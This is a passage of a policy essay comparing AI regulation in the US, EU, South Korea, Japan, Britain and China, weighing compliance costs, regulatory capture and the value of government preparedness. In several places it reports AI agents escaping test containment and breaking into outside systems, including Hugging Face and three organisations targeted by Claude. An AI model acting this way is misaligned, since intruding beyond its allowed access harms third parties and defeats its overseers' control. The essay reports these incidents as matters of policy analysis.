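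A sensible rule can also become outdated. Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, thinks developers release and revise AI tools faster than any committee can follow (Frazier (2026), in *The AI Future*). The state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, for example, will fail to cover dangerous models if developers learn to produce the same abilities with less computing, and will cover ordinary ones if computing becomes much cheaper.

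Legislatures have so far been fairly willing to revise their AI laws. New York rewrote its RAISE Act within months of passing it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then delayed it until June 2026, and the law firm Steptoe noted that lawmakers might still revise it. But both states made these changes before the laws took effect. More people have a reason to defend the rules once companies have paid to comply and auditors earn a living from them.

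Janet Kelly of the Alliance for a Better Future, a right-leaning advocacy group, told the outlet that the White House wants to avoid writing "a big rule book" that the next administration could misuse. But the next president will also inherit the powers that this one has used without a rule book. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic and OpenAI now seek the administration's approval each week for new users of their most advanced models. A statute with clear criteria and court review would leave a hostile president less room to misuse power than this arrangement does.

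### What compliance costs

Estimates of the cost of complying with AI rules vary widely. For the EU's AI Act, *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites high-end estimates of €400,000 for a system and a 17 percent increase in development costs. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) puts the cost for large general-purpose models at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the investment in each model. The Future Society wanted stricter rules for these models, so it had a reason to show that complying would be cheap. But both sets of figures may be about right for different companies, since a €400,000 bill is 40 percent of a €1 million project and 0.04 percent of a €1 billion one.

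American cost estimates are less reliable. The American Enterprise Institute's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* reports three AI chatbots' estimates of the work involved in a federal reporting rule for AI developers. The government estimated 333 hours for the first year, while ChatGPT estimated 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. The institute concludes that official sources systematically underestimate costs, but the chatbots' estimates are weak support for that because they vary fourfold and one is below the official figure. At $200 an hour, even Claude's estimate comes to $228,000, less than 0.05 percent of the revenue at which California counts a developer as large. Rinehart used four chatbots to estimate the cost of AB 1018 and got $2 million to $6 million per firm over a decade, which would hurt a small business far more. None of these figures measures what companies have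 spent.

Costs also multiply if every state writes different rules. Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, doubts that companies could "have a framework for 50 different states and really survive", according to NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. The differences are still modest for frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California's and New York's laws have the same scope, apart from a few added qualifiers in New York's.

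### Who gains from the rules

When every company must pay roughly the same fixed cost to comply, large companies bear it more easily, which can give incumbents an advantage even if legislators don't intend to favour anyone. Regulatory capture, in which regulated companies gain enough influence over the rules or the officials who apply them to turn regulation to their own benefit, is worse. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out new competitors.

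Both suspicions arose in August 2026, when OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI was already taking such measures after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and said the measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

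Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that these requirements could become a regulatory "moat" around OpenAI. Smaller developers would need more safety staff, monitoring technology and review committees. OpenAI made much the same argument in its 2025 letter opposing state requirements, writing that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary.

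If OpenAI's additions applied only above SB 53's $500 million revenue line, the companies Kimura worries about would mostly be exempt. The additions would then protect OpenAI mainly from rivals just above the line and start-ups approaching it. But a revenue threshold would also exempt a start-up with billions from investors and hardly any customers, which could still train a dangerous model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses other ways to draw the line, such as the number of employees or the cost of computing. Federal workplace rules, for example, partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury records. No measure of company size tracks danger closely, so duties that deal with the gravest risks should depend on what a model can do.

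Share prices offer some evidence that AI regulation favors established companies. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund study, examines share prices around April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Companies with both a deeper presence in the EU and faster AI hiring earned higher returns, and the study finds that neither size nor lobbying explains the result. Investors apparently expected experience with European regulation to be valuable. Such experience gives companies established in the EU an advantage, but this is different from regulatory capture.

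A safety duty on the provider of a frontier model can also reduce the burden on small firms that build products on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one provider and the firms that adapt its AI. Each firm wants a total level of safety k_m and supplies whatever the provider has not. If the provider invests n, it contributes n^ρ to the firms' safety, so each firm invests k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ). A rule that raises n therefore lets the firms spend less without reducing total investment in safety. But an overly strict rule may drive the provider out of the market. The model also assumes perfect enforcement, which no regulator achieves.

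Not all incumbents act as if regulation would enrich them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have opposed it, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given large sums to a political group that tries to weaken state rules. Self-regulation also invites capture, and more directly. Under the Accord, six companies meet to set the standards that apply to them, and no start-up takes part.

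### What European rules did to innovation

The best evidence that technology rules can reduce innovation concerns privacy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits how companies may use personal data. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the loss of about a third of the apps to GDPR, and found that the number of new apps entering the store fell by half. Using an economic model to compare the app market in the long run with and without GDPR, they estimated that the regulation reduced the benefit to consumers by about a third.

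But Google was removing low-quality apps from its store in the same years, so GDPR's effect is hard to isolate. The study is also stronger evidence against broad rules than against narrow ones, because GDPR applied to developers of every size, while the American frontier laws put their heaviest duties on a few very rich companies.

Tomić and Dragičević (2026) judge EU regulation much more favourably in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*. They used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to compare patenting before and after GDPR, the European Green Deal and the AI Act. EU patenting rose in absolute terms after all three. After GDPR, privacy patents from the EU grew by 22.6 percent, compared with 47.4 percent for American ones. But among patents with applicants or inventors in several countries, which they treat as a sign of quality, the EU led by 70.9 percent to 44.2 percent.

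The EU spends a smaller share of its economy on research than the United States. In an analysis of 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, strictness of regulation accounted for 1.7 percent of that gap, with an uncertainty range of −4.0 to 9.7 percent. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research spending each accounted for far more of it.

These results don't justify confidence that AI rules are harmless. The AI comparison sets the average for 2016 to 2020 against 2021 alone, the year the act was proposed and three years before it became law, so it measures how inventors behaved before anyone had to comply. The index of regulation covers product markets in general, not AI. One of the GDPR tests ranks the EU's change against those of 11 other countries, so however much damage GDPR had done, the p-value could not have fallen below 1/12 (about 0.083), which misses the usual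 0.05 threshold.

Surveys of developers are more negative. FII Institute's *Politics is local but AI is everywhere* cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60 percent of EU and UK developers reported launch delays. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* reports that a third of European developers at small companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, while 60 percent had not. Companies have a reason to complain about rules they dislike, and a removed feature may have been unsafe. But uncertainty about what the law covers does harm. The FII Institute notes that the European Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to count as high risk, while nearly a third of the EU's AI start-ups thought theirs would.

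Blocking a model entirely costs more. Italy banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 percent during the ban, according to a study summarised in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by the asset manager Mirova. That is a good reason to make a power to block models narrow and quick to review, but it is little evidence of what publishing a safety plan would cost.

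### Whether rules would hand the lead to China

Johnson argues that a moratorium on AI development would cost America its edge over China, with serious consequences for national security. In a television interview, he also warned that "China will overlap us" if the government begins to regulate (Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", said in June that America led by six to nine months and that overregulation could end that lead, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in January that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

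A lead that small makes long delays risky, but the length of the delay depends on the rule. If every American developer had to submit each finished model for a 30-day review, the public would get each model a month later. Developers could work on the next model during the review, so the lead would shrink by a month only once.

A compulsory wait before developers may use a new model in their own research is more serious, because it can slow every generation. If American developers would otherwise produce a new generation every six months, a 60-day wait of the kind Amodei proposes would add two months to each. An eight-month lead would then disappear after four generations, or 32 months. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that research stops during the wait and that Chinese developers, gaining nothing from copying American models, do not slow down when the Americans do. Still,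 it shows why Amodei also wants an agreement with China. Johnson rejects an international agency to regulate AI, but he too expects Trump and President Xi Jinping to "make commitments to one another".

Other rules, such as a duty to guard frontier models' weights well, would protect America's lead, because a thief who steals the weights saves months of work. China also regulates AI, so its developers face rules too.

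Avoiding new legislation does not guarantee speed either. June's export controls on Anthropic's Fable formally covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone to be sure it complied, according to GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions*. Many considered Fable the most capable model then available to the public.

Higgins offers the car industry as a warning. German and Japanese manufacturers automated sooner than their American rivals, and foreign companies' share of the American market rose from 21.2 to 26.1 percent between 1979 and 1980. The foreign companies were also selling more fuel-efficient cars during a recession, so automation explains only part of the change. The example is a good argument against trying to save jobs by stopping businesses from adopting AI, but a duty to test frontier models would not stop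 businesses from adopting it.

### Whether existing law is enough

Clément Delangue said in September that the legal system for cyberattacks "is already working well today" and mainly needs enforcement and some adaptation to AI, according to Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026). He holds this view even though running Hugging Face gives him more reason than most to want new rules. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, likewise favours giving police and regulators the resources to adapt, since theft by computer is already illegal.

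Existing law already covers many harms from AI. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot. Schonander and MacCarthy point out that AI companies have no exemption from current law, and that Section 230 generally does not protect them from liability for what their own models write. People have sued AI companies for defamation and wrongful death, and one case has settled.

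July's break-in is a harder test for existing law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who intentionally access computers without authorisation. OpenAI had not assigned Hugging Face to its agents as a target, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the intrusion. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but it could expect little compensation because the damage was slight. The Act also did not require OpenAI to show beforehand that its test environment would contain the agents. The break-in is a fair example of existing law demonstrably falling short, which is the Competitive Enterprise Institute's condition for new legislation. Schonander and MacCarthy accordingly want Congress to reaffirm consumer law for everyday harms and pass new law for catastrophic ones.

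The White House would rather leave oversight to existing agencies, each in its own sector, than create a new federal body to write AI rules. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, supports this approach and compares the alternative to regulating power stations and toasters under the same rulebook. The comparison is apt, but governments regulate both, so it does not favour relying on sector agencies alone. A health regulator can assess an AI system that reads scans, but it has no authority over how a developer contains its AI agents during training.

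### Making rules easier to correct

Frazier accepts that governments will have to regulate, and wants laws with expiry dates and mandatory reviews. An expiry date addresses the fear that a bad rule will last for decades, because its supporters must win another vote to keep it. But a good rule can also lapse if legislators fail to act. In July 2023 a federal programme that protected about 3,200 high-risk chemical plants against terrorism expired because Congress did not renew it, and inspectors lost their authority. A mandatory review that leaves the rule in force until legislators change it avoids that risk, but makes a bad rule harder to remove.

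Legislators can also set an outcome and let companies choose the method. American law, for example, limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and manufacturers may meet that limit however they like. A similar rule for AI could require companies to prevent agents under test from reaching outside systems, without specifying the containment software. The rule would stay useful as techniques changed, and a small company with a cheaper method could use it.

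Rules that specify an outcome work only if a regulator can observe that outcome before anyone gets hurt. Inspectors can measure lead in a toy, and testers can try to get an agent out of its enclosure. But they cannot directly measure the chance that a model will one day help someone start an epidemic. For such dangers, legislators have to require procedures such as tests and security checks, which are the rules most likely to go out of date. A law can name the danger and require testing for it, and let a technical agency update the tests.

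## What countries with and without binding AI laws have done

If preparing for AI requires binding law, countries with one should be better prepared than those without. By late 2026, the European Union, South Korea and China had binding rules for AI developers, Japan had a statute without penalties, and the United Kingdom had no AI statute.

| | Main AI law | In force | Who enforces it | Penalties for developers |
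|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | AI Office for these models, national authorities for most other AI | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | January 2026, with no penalties for at least a year | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
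| Japan | AI Promotion Act | September 2025 | Nobody, though a body led by the prime minister coordinates policy | None |
| United Kingdom | None | Not applicable | Existing regulators, each in its own field | None specific to AI |
| China | Interim Measures for generative AI services, and related rules | August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

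### The European Union

The AI Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and puts strict duties on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and underlie chatbots and agents. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

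Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Unlike a company that stays out of the Accord, Meta must still meet the AI Act's requirements, and it must find its own way to prove that it does.

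The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, used its new powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The office also contacted more than 30 other companies because they had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. Some of these companies may not have missed a deadline, since the act gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

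The summer's escapes, which involved both OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's Claude, were a harder test of the AI Act. Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during security evaluations, after a testing partner mistakenly left it with real internet access. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. On 6 November the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

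This is better than the situation in the United States, where no federal law required such reports. It also shows a limit of incident reporting, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed.

The Commission received the companies' answers on 24 November and had imposed no penalty by early December, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

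The act may not cover the escapes. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could act only after containment had failed. KultureGeek points to a stronger basis in Article 55, which requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise from developing them.

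The office is also small, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example about computing power and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

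The EU has postponed the part of the act that matters most to workers. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the duties for high-risk systems used in hiring, education and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Technical standards, official guidance and some national authorities were not ready, according to *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal* (Borg Bugeja, 2026). Virkkunen said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules" (TRT World, *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the act overregulates high-risk systems, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says the EU has only gained time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

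The delay did not affect the duties for general-purpose models, and the same amendment gave the AI Office stronger powers, including inspections and daily penalties. But two years after passing the law in 2024, the EU could not give employers the means to comply with it. Even without the delay, the postponed rules would have governed how employers use AI to evaluate workers and would not have helped people whose jobs AI takes over. Member states still control most employment policy.

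### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, it regulates "high-impact" AI in critical sectors, the safety of "high-performance" models, and the labelling of AI-generated content. The government counts a system as high-impact only if it makes decisions without human intervention, and said no Korean service did. It also said no model in the world yet met the criteria for high performance, which include a very high level of training computation. Therefore, only the labelling rules applied to anyone when the law took effect.

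Korea plans to enforce its law lightly. The ministry will not investigate or penalise companies for at least the first year, and it may extend that period. After that, it will fine a company only for ignoring an order to correct a violation. Foreign companies above certain thresholds, including global revenue of 1 trillion won, must appoint a representative in Korea. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) names OpenAI and Google as the companies affected. The maximum fine would be 0.003 percent of a year's revenue for a company at the 1 trillion won threshold.

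The act does more to organise the government than to constrain developers. It sets up a presidential council on AI strategy, gives the country's AI Safety Institute a legal basis and requires the science minister to present a policy plan every three years. It also authorises support for research, start-ups, data centres and specialist training (Cho, 2026, *Could you be fined for AI content?*). This support helps Korea build and use AI but offers little to a bookkeeper whose job disappears. In August the government added national ethics principles, which have no legal force. Experts complained that the principles lacked specific standards (Lee, 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*).

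Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, asks businesses to cooperate with government policy. The government may investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and then give advice and guidance, but the act sets no fines or other penalties. Existing laws on privacy, copyright and crime still apply.

The act also created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which includes the whole cabinet, and required a national plan. The plan, which the cabinet approved in December 2025, mainly addresses the country's low use of AI. A government survey found that only about 27 percent of people in Japan had ever used generative AI, compared with 69 percent in the United States and 81 percent in China. Japan chose a light law partly to encourage adoption. The government also promised to enlarge its AI Safety Institute, which had only a few dozen staff. A cabinet could have done most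 of this without a statute, but the act obliges later cabinets to keep a plan.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no AI law, but it has the strongest public-sector expertise on frontier models in Europe. Its AI Security Institute opened in 2023 with £100 million and exemptions from the usual civil service rules on hiring and pay, and it assembled a team of leading researchers within three months. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the government has since pledged another £240 million and that the institute has a team that tracks warning signs and briefs decision makers. It estimates, with the help of a government source, that at least 300 people in the institute and its parent ministry work on AI monitoring and policy.

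The EU's AI Office started with €46 million, less than half of the £100 million (about €113 million) that Britain's institute initially received. The EU also has more than six times Britain's population, so Britain spent about sixteen times as much per inhabitant. The AI Office has less freedom to set pay and no mandate for defence or national security, which member states have kept for themselves.

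The institute's weakness is that it tests models only with developers' consent. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but it has not introduced a bill. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. According to Business Quarter, Burnham indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

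One argument for that order is that a British law would mostly bind American companies, which could respond by releasing their models later in Britain. But principles that governments agree on do not bind companies until each country writes them into its own law, so Britain may still need to pass the bill later.

In January 2026, the government promised to offer free AI training to 10 million workers by 2030. It also set up a unit to study AI's effects on jobs. Neither step required new legislation.

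### China

China has enforced its AI rules longer than any of the others. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, which in practice means it needs approval before release. Under the technical standard for these assessments, a developer keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. About 300 services had registered by the end of 2024. In a campaign that began in April 2025, regulators acted against more than 3,500 AI products.

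Most of this enforcement concerns political content, fraud and fake images. The rules also exempt models that companies develop and use without offering them to the public, so they would not cover automated AI research or an agent that escaped from an internal test. China's guidance on loss of control is voluntary. China's example shows that a state can make developers wait for approval and still have a large AI industry, but it provides little evidence about whether such approval would catch the dangers that worry Amodei.

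The government is also pushing for rapid AI adoption across the economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Under the plan, officials are to assess the risks to employment and favour uses that create jobs. Ordinary labour law gives workers some protection. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a worker dismissed after his employer automated his job with AI. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own choice, not an unforeseeable change in circumstances.

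### How experts rate Europe's readiness

Negele and colleagues asked whether Europe is ready for AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, which they think could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They reviewed about 300 sources between July and November 2025 and assessed whether European governments understand where frontier AI is going, whether Europe has a strong position in the AI supply chain, and whether its strategies are coherent and well funded.

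Negele and colleagues praise the AI Act as the first comprehensive framework of its kind, but conclude that Europe "is not adequately prepared". European models trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. Europe had about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and EU start-ups attracted about 6 percent of AI venture funding. Plans were scattered across departments and member states.

Their verdict is a judgement based on a literature review, not a score, and they do not fully apply the same test to any other region. Much of it concerns Europe's ability to build AI. A country could buy all its AI abroad and still be good at spotting job losses and handling emergencies, though it would be more exposed if a foreign government cut off its access. The finding about awareness bears most directly on preparation, and in that area Europe lacks people and money more than legal powers.

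They recommend that the Commission's president order a preparedness report within six months. Among other things, the report should identify which events ought to trigger faster decision-making, such as models that work alone on month-long tasks or widespread disruption of the labour market. They admit that only 43 of the 383 recommendations in the EU's last report of this kind, Mario Draghi's on competitiveness, had been fully implemented after a year.

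Europe has since produced more plans. In September 2026 a group that included the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager called for €100 billion to triple Europe's share of computing capacity by 2030, and for crisis plans that cover AI threats. Vestager said that governments "are either not taking AI seriously or are focusing on other priorities" (Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026)). Two months later the Commission's envoy for industrial AI presented a blueprint with the same computing target, but the blueprint is still only advisory.

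Before any of these duties applied, experts in a survey had anticipated the staffing problem. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey that maps where experts disagree instead of pushing them towards consensus. In April 2024 they invited 203 specialists in European AI policy. Twenty-two answered the first round and nineteen the second, 29 different people in all.

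| Statement or question | Result |
|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 81% thought this likely |
| The EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice | 80% disagreed, 10% agreed |
| Enough resources for enforcement, as a way to keep the AI Act up to date | 67% called this very important |
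| A definition of AI that does not depend on particular technologies, for the same purpose | 33% called this very important |
| The EU's rules will drive companies, investors and skilled workers elsewhere | 19% thought this likely, 46% unlikely |
| Strong global institutions for governing AI will exist by 2030 | 86% thought this desirable, 28% likely |

With so few respondents, one person's answer changes a result by about five percentage points. Only two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second, so the survey mostly reflects the views of people who write, study or campaign for rules. This makes the answers on self-regulation and on companies leaving less reliable. It matters less for the answer on enforcement, because a panel that favoured regulation had no obvious reason to rate the regulator's budget above the wording of the law. The AI Office's evaluation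 unit is small, which suggests that the respondents were right to worry about enforcement.

One respondent said voluntary testing had failed in Britain because developers had promised early access to their models but not given it. More than a year later, Negele and colleagues credited Britain with wide-ranging access to leading American models, so access may have improved.

### Having a law and being prepared

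Comparisons like these cannot show how much a law improves safety. There are only five cases, and by December 2026 the EU had been able to fine model providers for four months. The countries also differ in other ways. In one count, the United States had produced 59 leading models, China 35, and Europe, including Britain, two (Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*). Four of the five governments therefore mostly regulate companies based elsewhere. Their experience is a poor guide to what a law would do in the United States, whose government could regulate the developers directly but also has a larger industry to lose.

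Laws can also affect countries that did not pass them. A developer that improves its testing to satisfy the EU will often use the same procedure everywhere, so Japan and Britain may benefit too. This makes it hard to tell which country's policy caused a change. In January 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were making sexualised images of real people and posting them on X. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation under its online safety law, the EU opened one under its Digital Services Act, and Japan's government asked X for improvements. X restricted the feature worldwide in mid-January, before the EU opened its formal investigation, so it is unclear which government's pressure mattered most. Neither investigation relied on a law written specifically for AI.

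Still, even a few cases can disprove a general claim. The EU has the most demanding law for frontier models of the five, but its own commissioner learned of some incidents from the news, so a binding law is not enough to keep a government well informed. Britain recruited its experts without a statute, so a country can build expertise before it passes a law. South Korea had safety rules for frontier AI at a time when, by its own account, those rules covered no model.

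The AI Office can demand documents from OpenAI and fine it for misleading answers. Britain's institute cannot, but it has more people able to judge whether the documents are right. A country needs both legal powers and expert staff to detect dangers inside private companies, and none of these five clearly has both for frontier models. Governments depend less on companies when dealing with job losses, because they can find most of the evidence in their own tax and employment records and pay for training from their own budgets. Yet none of the five has made help for displaced workers a central part of its AI legislation.

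Negele and colleagues think Europe's lack of awareness should be easier to fix than its other weaknesses, because the experts exist and governments mainly need the political will to hire them.

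## Building government's ability to act before deciding to restrict AI

A government that hires experts on frontier AI has not committed itself to restricting it. This leaves room for a middle position: avoid heavy rules for now, but build the knowledge, staff and legal powers to act quickly if AI turns out to need them. Two legal researchers, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the case for it from four assumptions:

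- AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did may arrive within ten years.
- Nobody can yet tell what such AI will be able to do, what harm it might cause or how best to govern it.
- Governments will have to oversee it to some degree, because it will have military uses.
- Building the institutions to do so takes years.

Winter and Bullock share the free-market critics' distrust of early rules. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to regulate home taping but became mostly obsolete, because of the personal computer, almost as soon as Congress passed it. But they point out that people who think governments overregulated nuclear power stations do not want a free market in nuclear weapons.

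They call their strategy radical because they would put almost no limit on what governments spend on it. Even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing, they argue, the stakes are so high that the other 5 percent justifies the money. That reasoning would justify almost any harmless measure, so it does not help a government decide what to do first. They would have governments do the following:

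- require companies to report confidentially on their most advanced models, publish less sensitive information, and later submit to audits
- protect employees who warn an agency about serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law
- let agencies define which models the rules cover, and write rules that take effect only after a specified trigger
- test models themselves, and pay for independent testers
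- set security standards for model weights, and make them a condition of federal contracts
- hire faster, and keep a reserve of private experts to call on in an emergency
- leave state AI laws in place until Congress has decided what should replace them

Some of these are legal duties on companies, so the middle position still needs some binding law. Winter and Bullock favour duties that produce information, because they are a small burden. They estimate that a reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

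The argument for flexible definitions rests on a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the $100 million threshold without waiting for the legislature to pass a new bill.

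### What the option is worth

Suppose AI may turn out to be so dangerous that the country has to restrict it. If it is dangerous and unrestricted, it does 100 units of harm. Restricting it prevents that harm but costs 20 units in lost benefits, whether or not AI was dangerous. The government has three choices today:

- It does nothing. It loses 100 if AI is dangerous and nothing if AI is safe.
- It restricts AI now and loses 20 either way.
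- It spends 2 on preparation and decides later. If AI is safe, it loses only the 2. If AI is dangerous and the preparation works, it restricts AI in time and loses another 20. If the preparation fails, it loses another 100.

Let p be the chance that AI is dangerous, and w the chance that preparation works when the country needs it. The expected loss from preparing is 2 + p(20w + 100(1 − w)).

| Chance that AI is dangerous | Do nothing | Restrict now | Prepare, and it always works | Prepare, and it works half the time |
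|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 20 | 3 | 5 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 12 | 32 |

At 20 percent, doing nothing and restricting AI now are equally bad, and reliable preparation is better than either by 14 units. This difference is the option value, or what the country gains by deciding after it has learned more. Preparation that works only half the time is still better by 6 units.

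If there is a 50 percent chance that AI is dangerous, preparation has to work more than 80 percent of the time to beat restricting AI now. Someone who thinks AI is probably dangerous therefore has to be very confident in the government before agreeing to wait. Different estimates of w, the chance that preparation works, can divide people as much as different views of AI itself.

Preparation works only if a warning comes in time and the government can still act on it. If each condition independently has an 80 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting both is 64 percent.

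A prepared government might also restrict AI needlessly. Winter and Bullock take this objection seriously, since officials with new tools may look for reasons to use them. But in the example, if AI has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous and preparation always works when needed, officials would have to restrict safe AI 87.5 percent of the time for preparing to be as bad as the alternatives. If preparation works only half the time, the figure falls to 37.5 percent.

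Winter and Bullock would rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, seemed to them to be misusing such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. Their caution is understandable, but a government with excellent information and no power to stop a model would have to ask Congress for that power during the emergency. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. The government showed in June that export controls can fill part of the gap, but they were not designed for that purpose.

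### How a government can lose the option

Legal powers can lapse. The Commerce Department never finished its reporting rule because President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on. An agency that depends on one president's order may likewise no longer exist when the next president needs it.

Technology can also take away the option to restrict AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI by the time they want to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI development. Under the strict restraints he has in mind, states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, limit research that makes training more efficient, and verify one another's compliance.

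Barnett identifies 15 developments that would make this harder and judges whether governments could reverse them.

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods, new kinds of AI that need far less computing, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI that can run and copy itself without human help |
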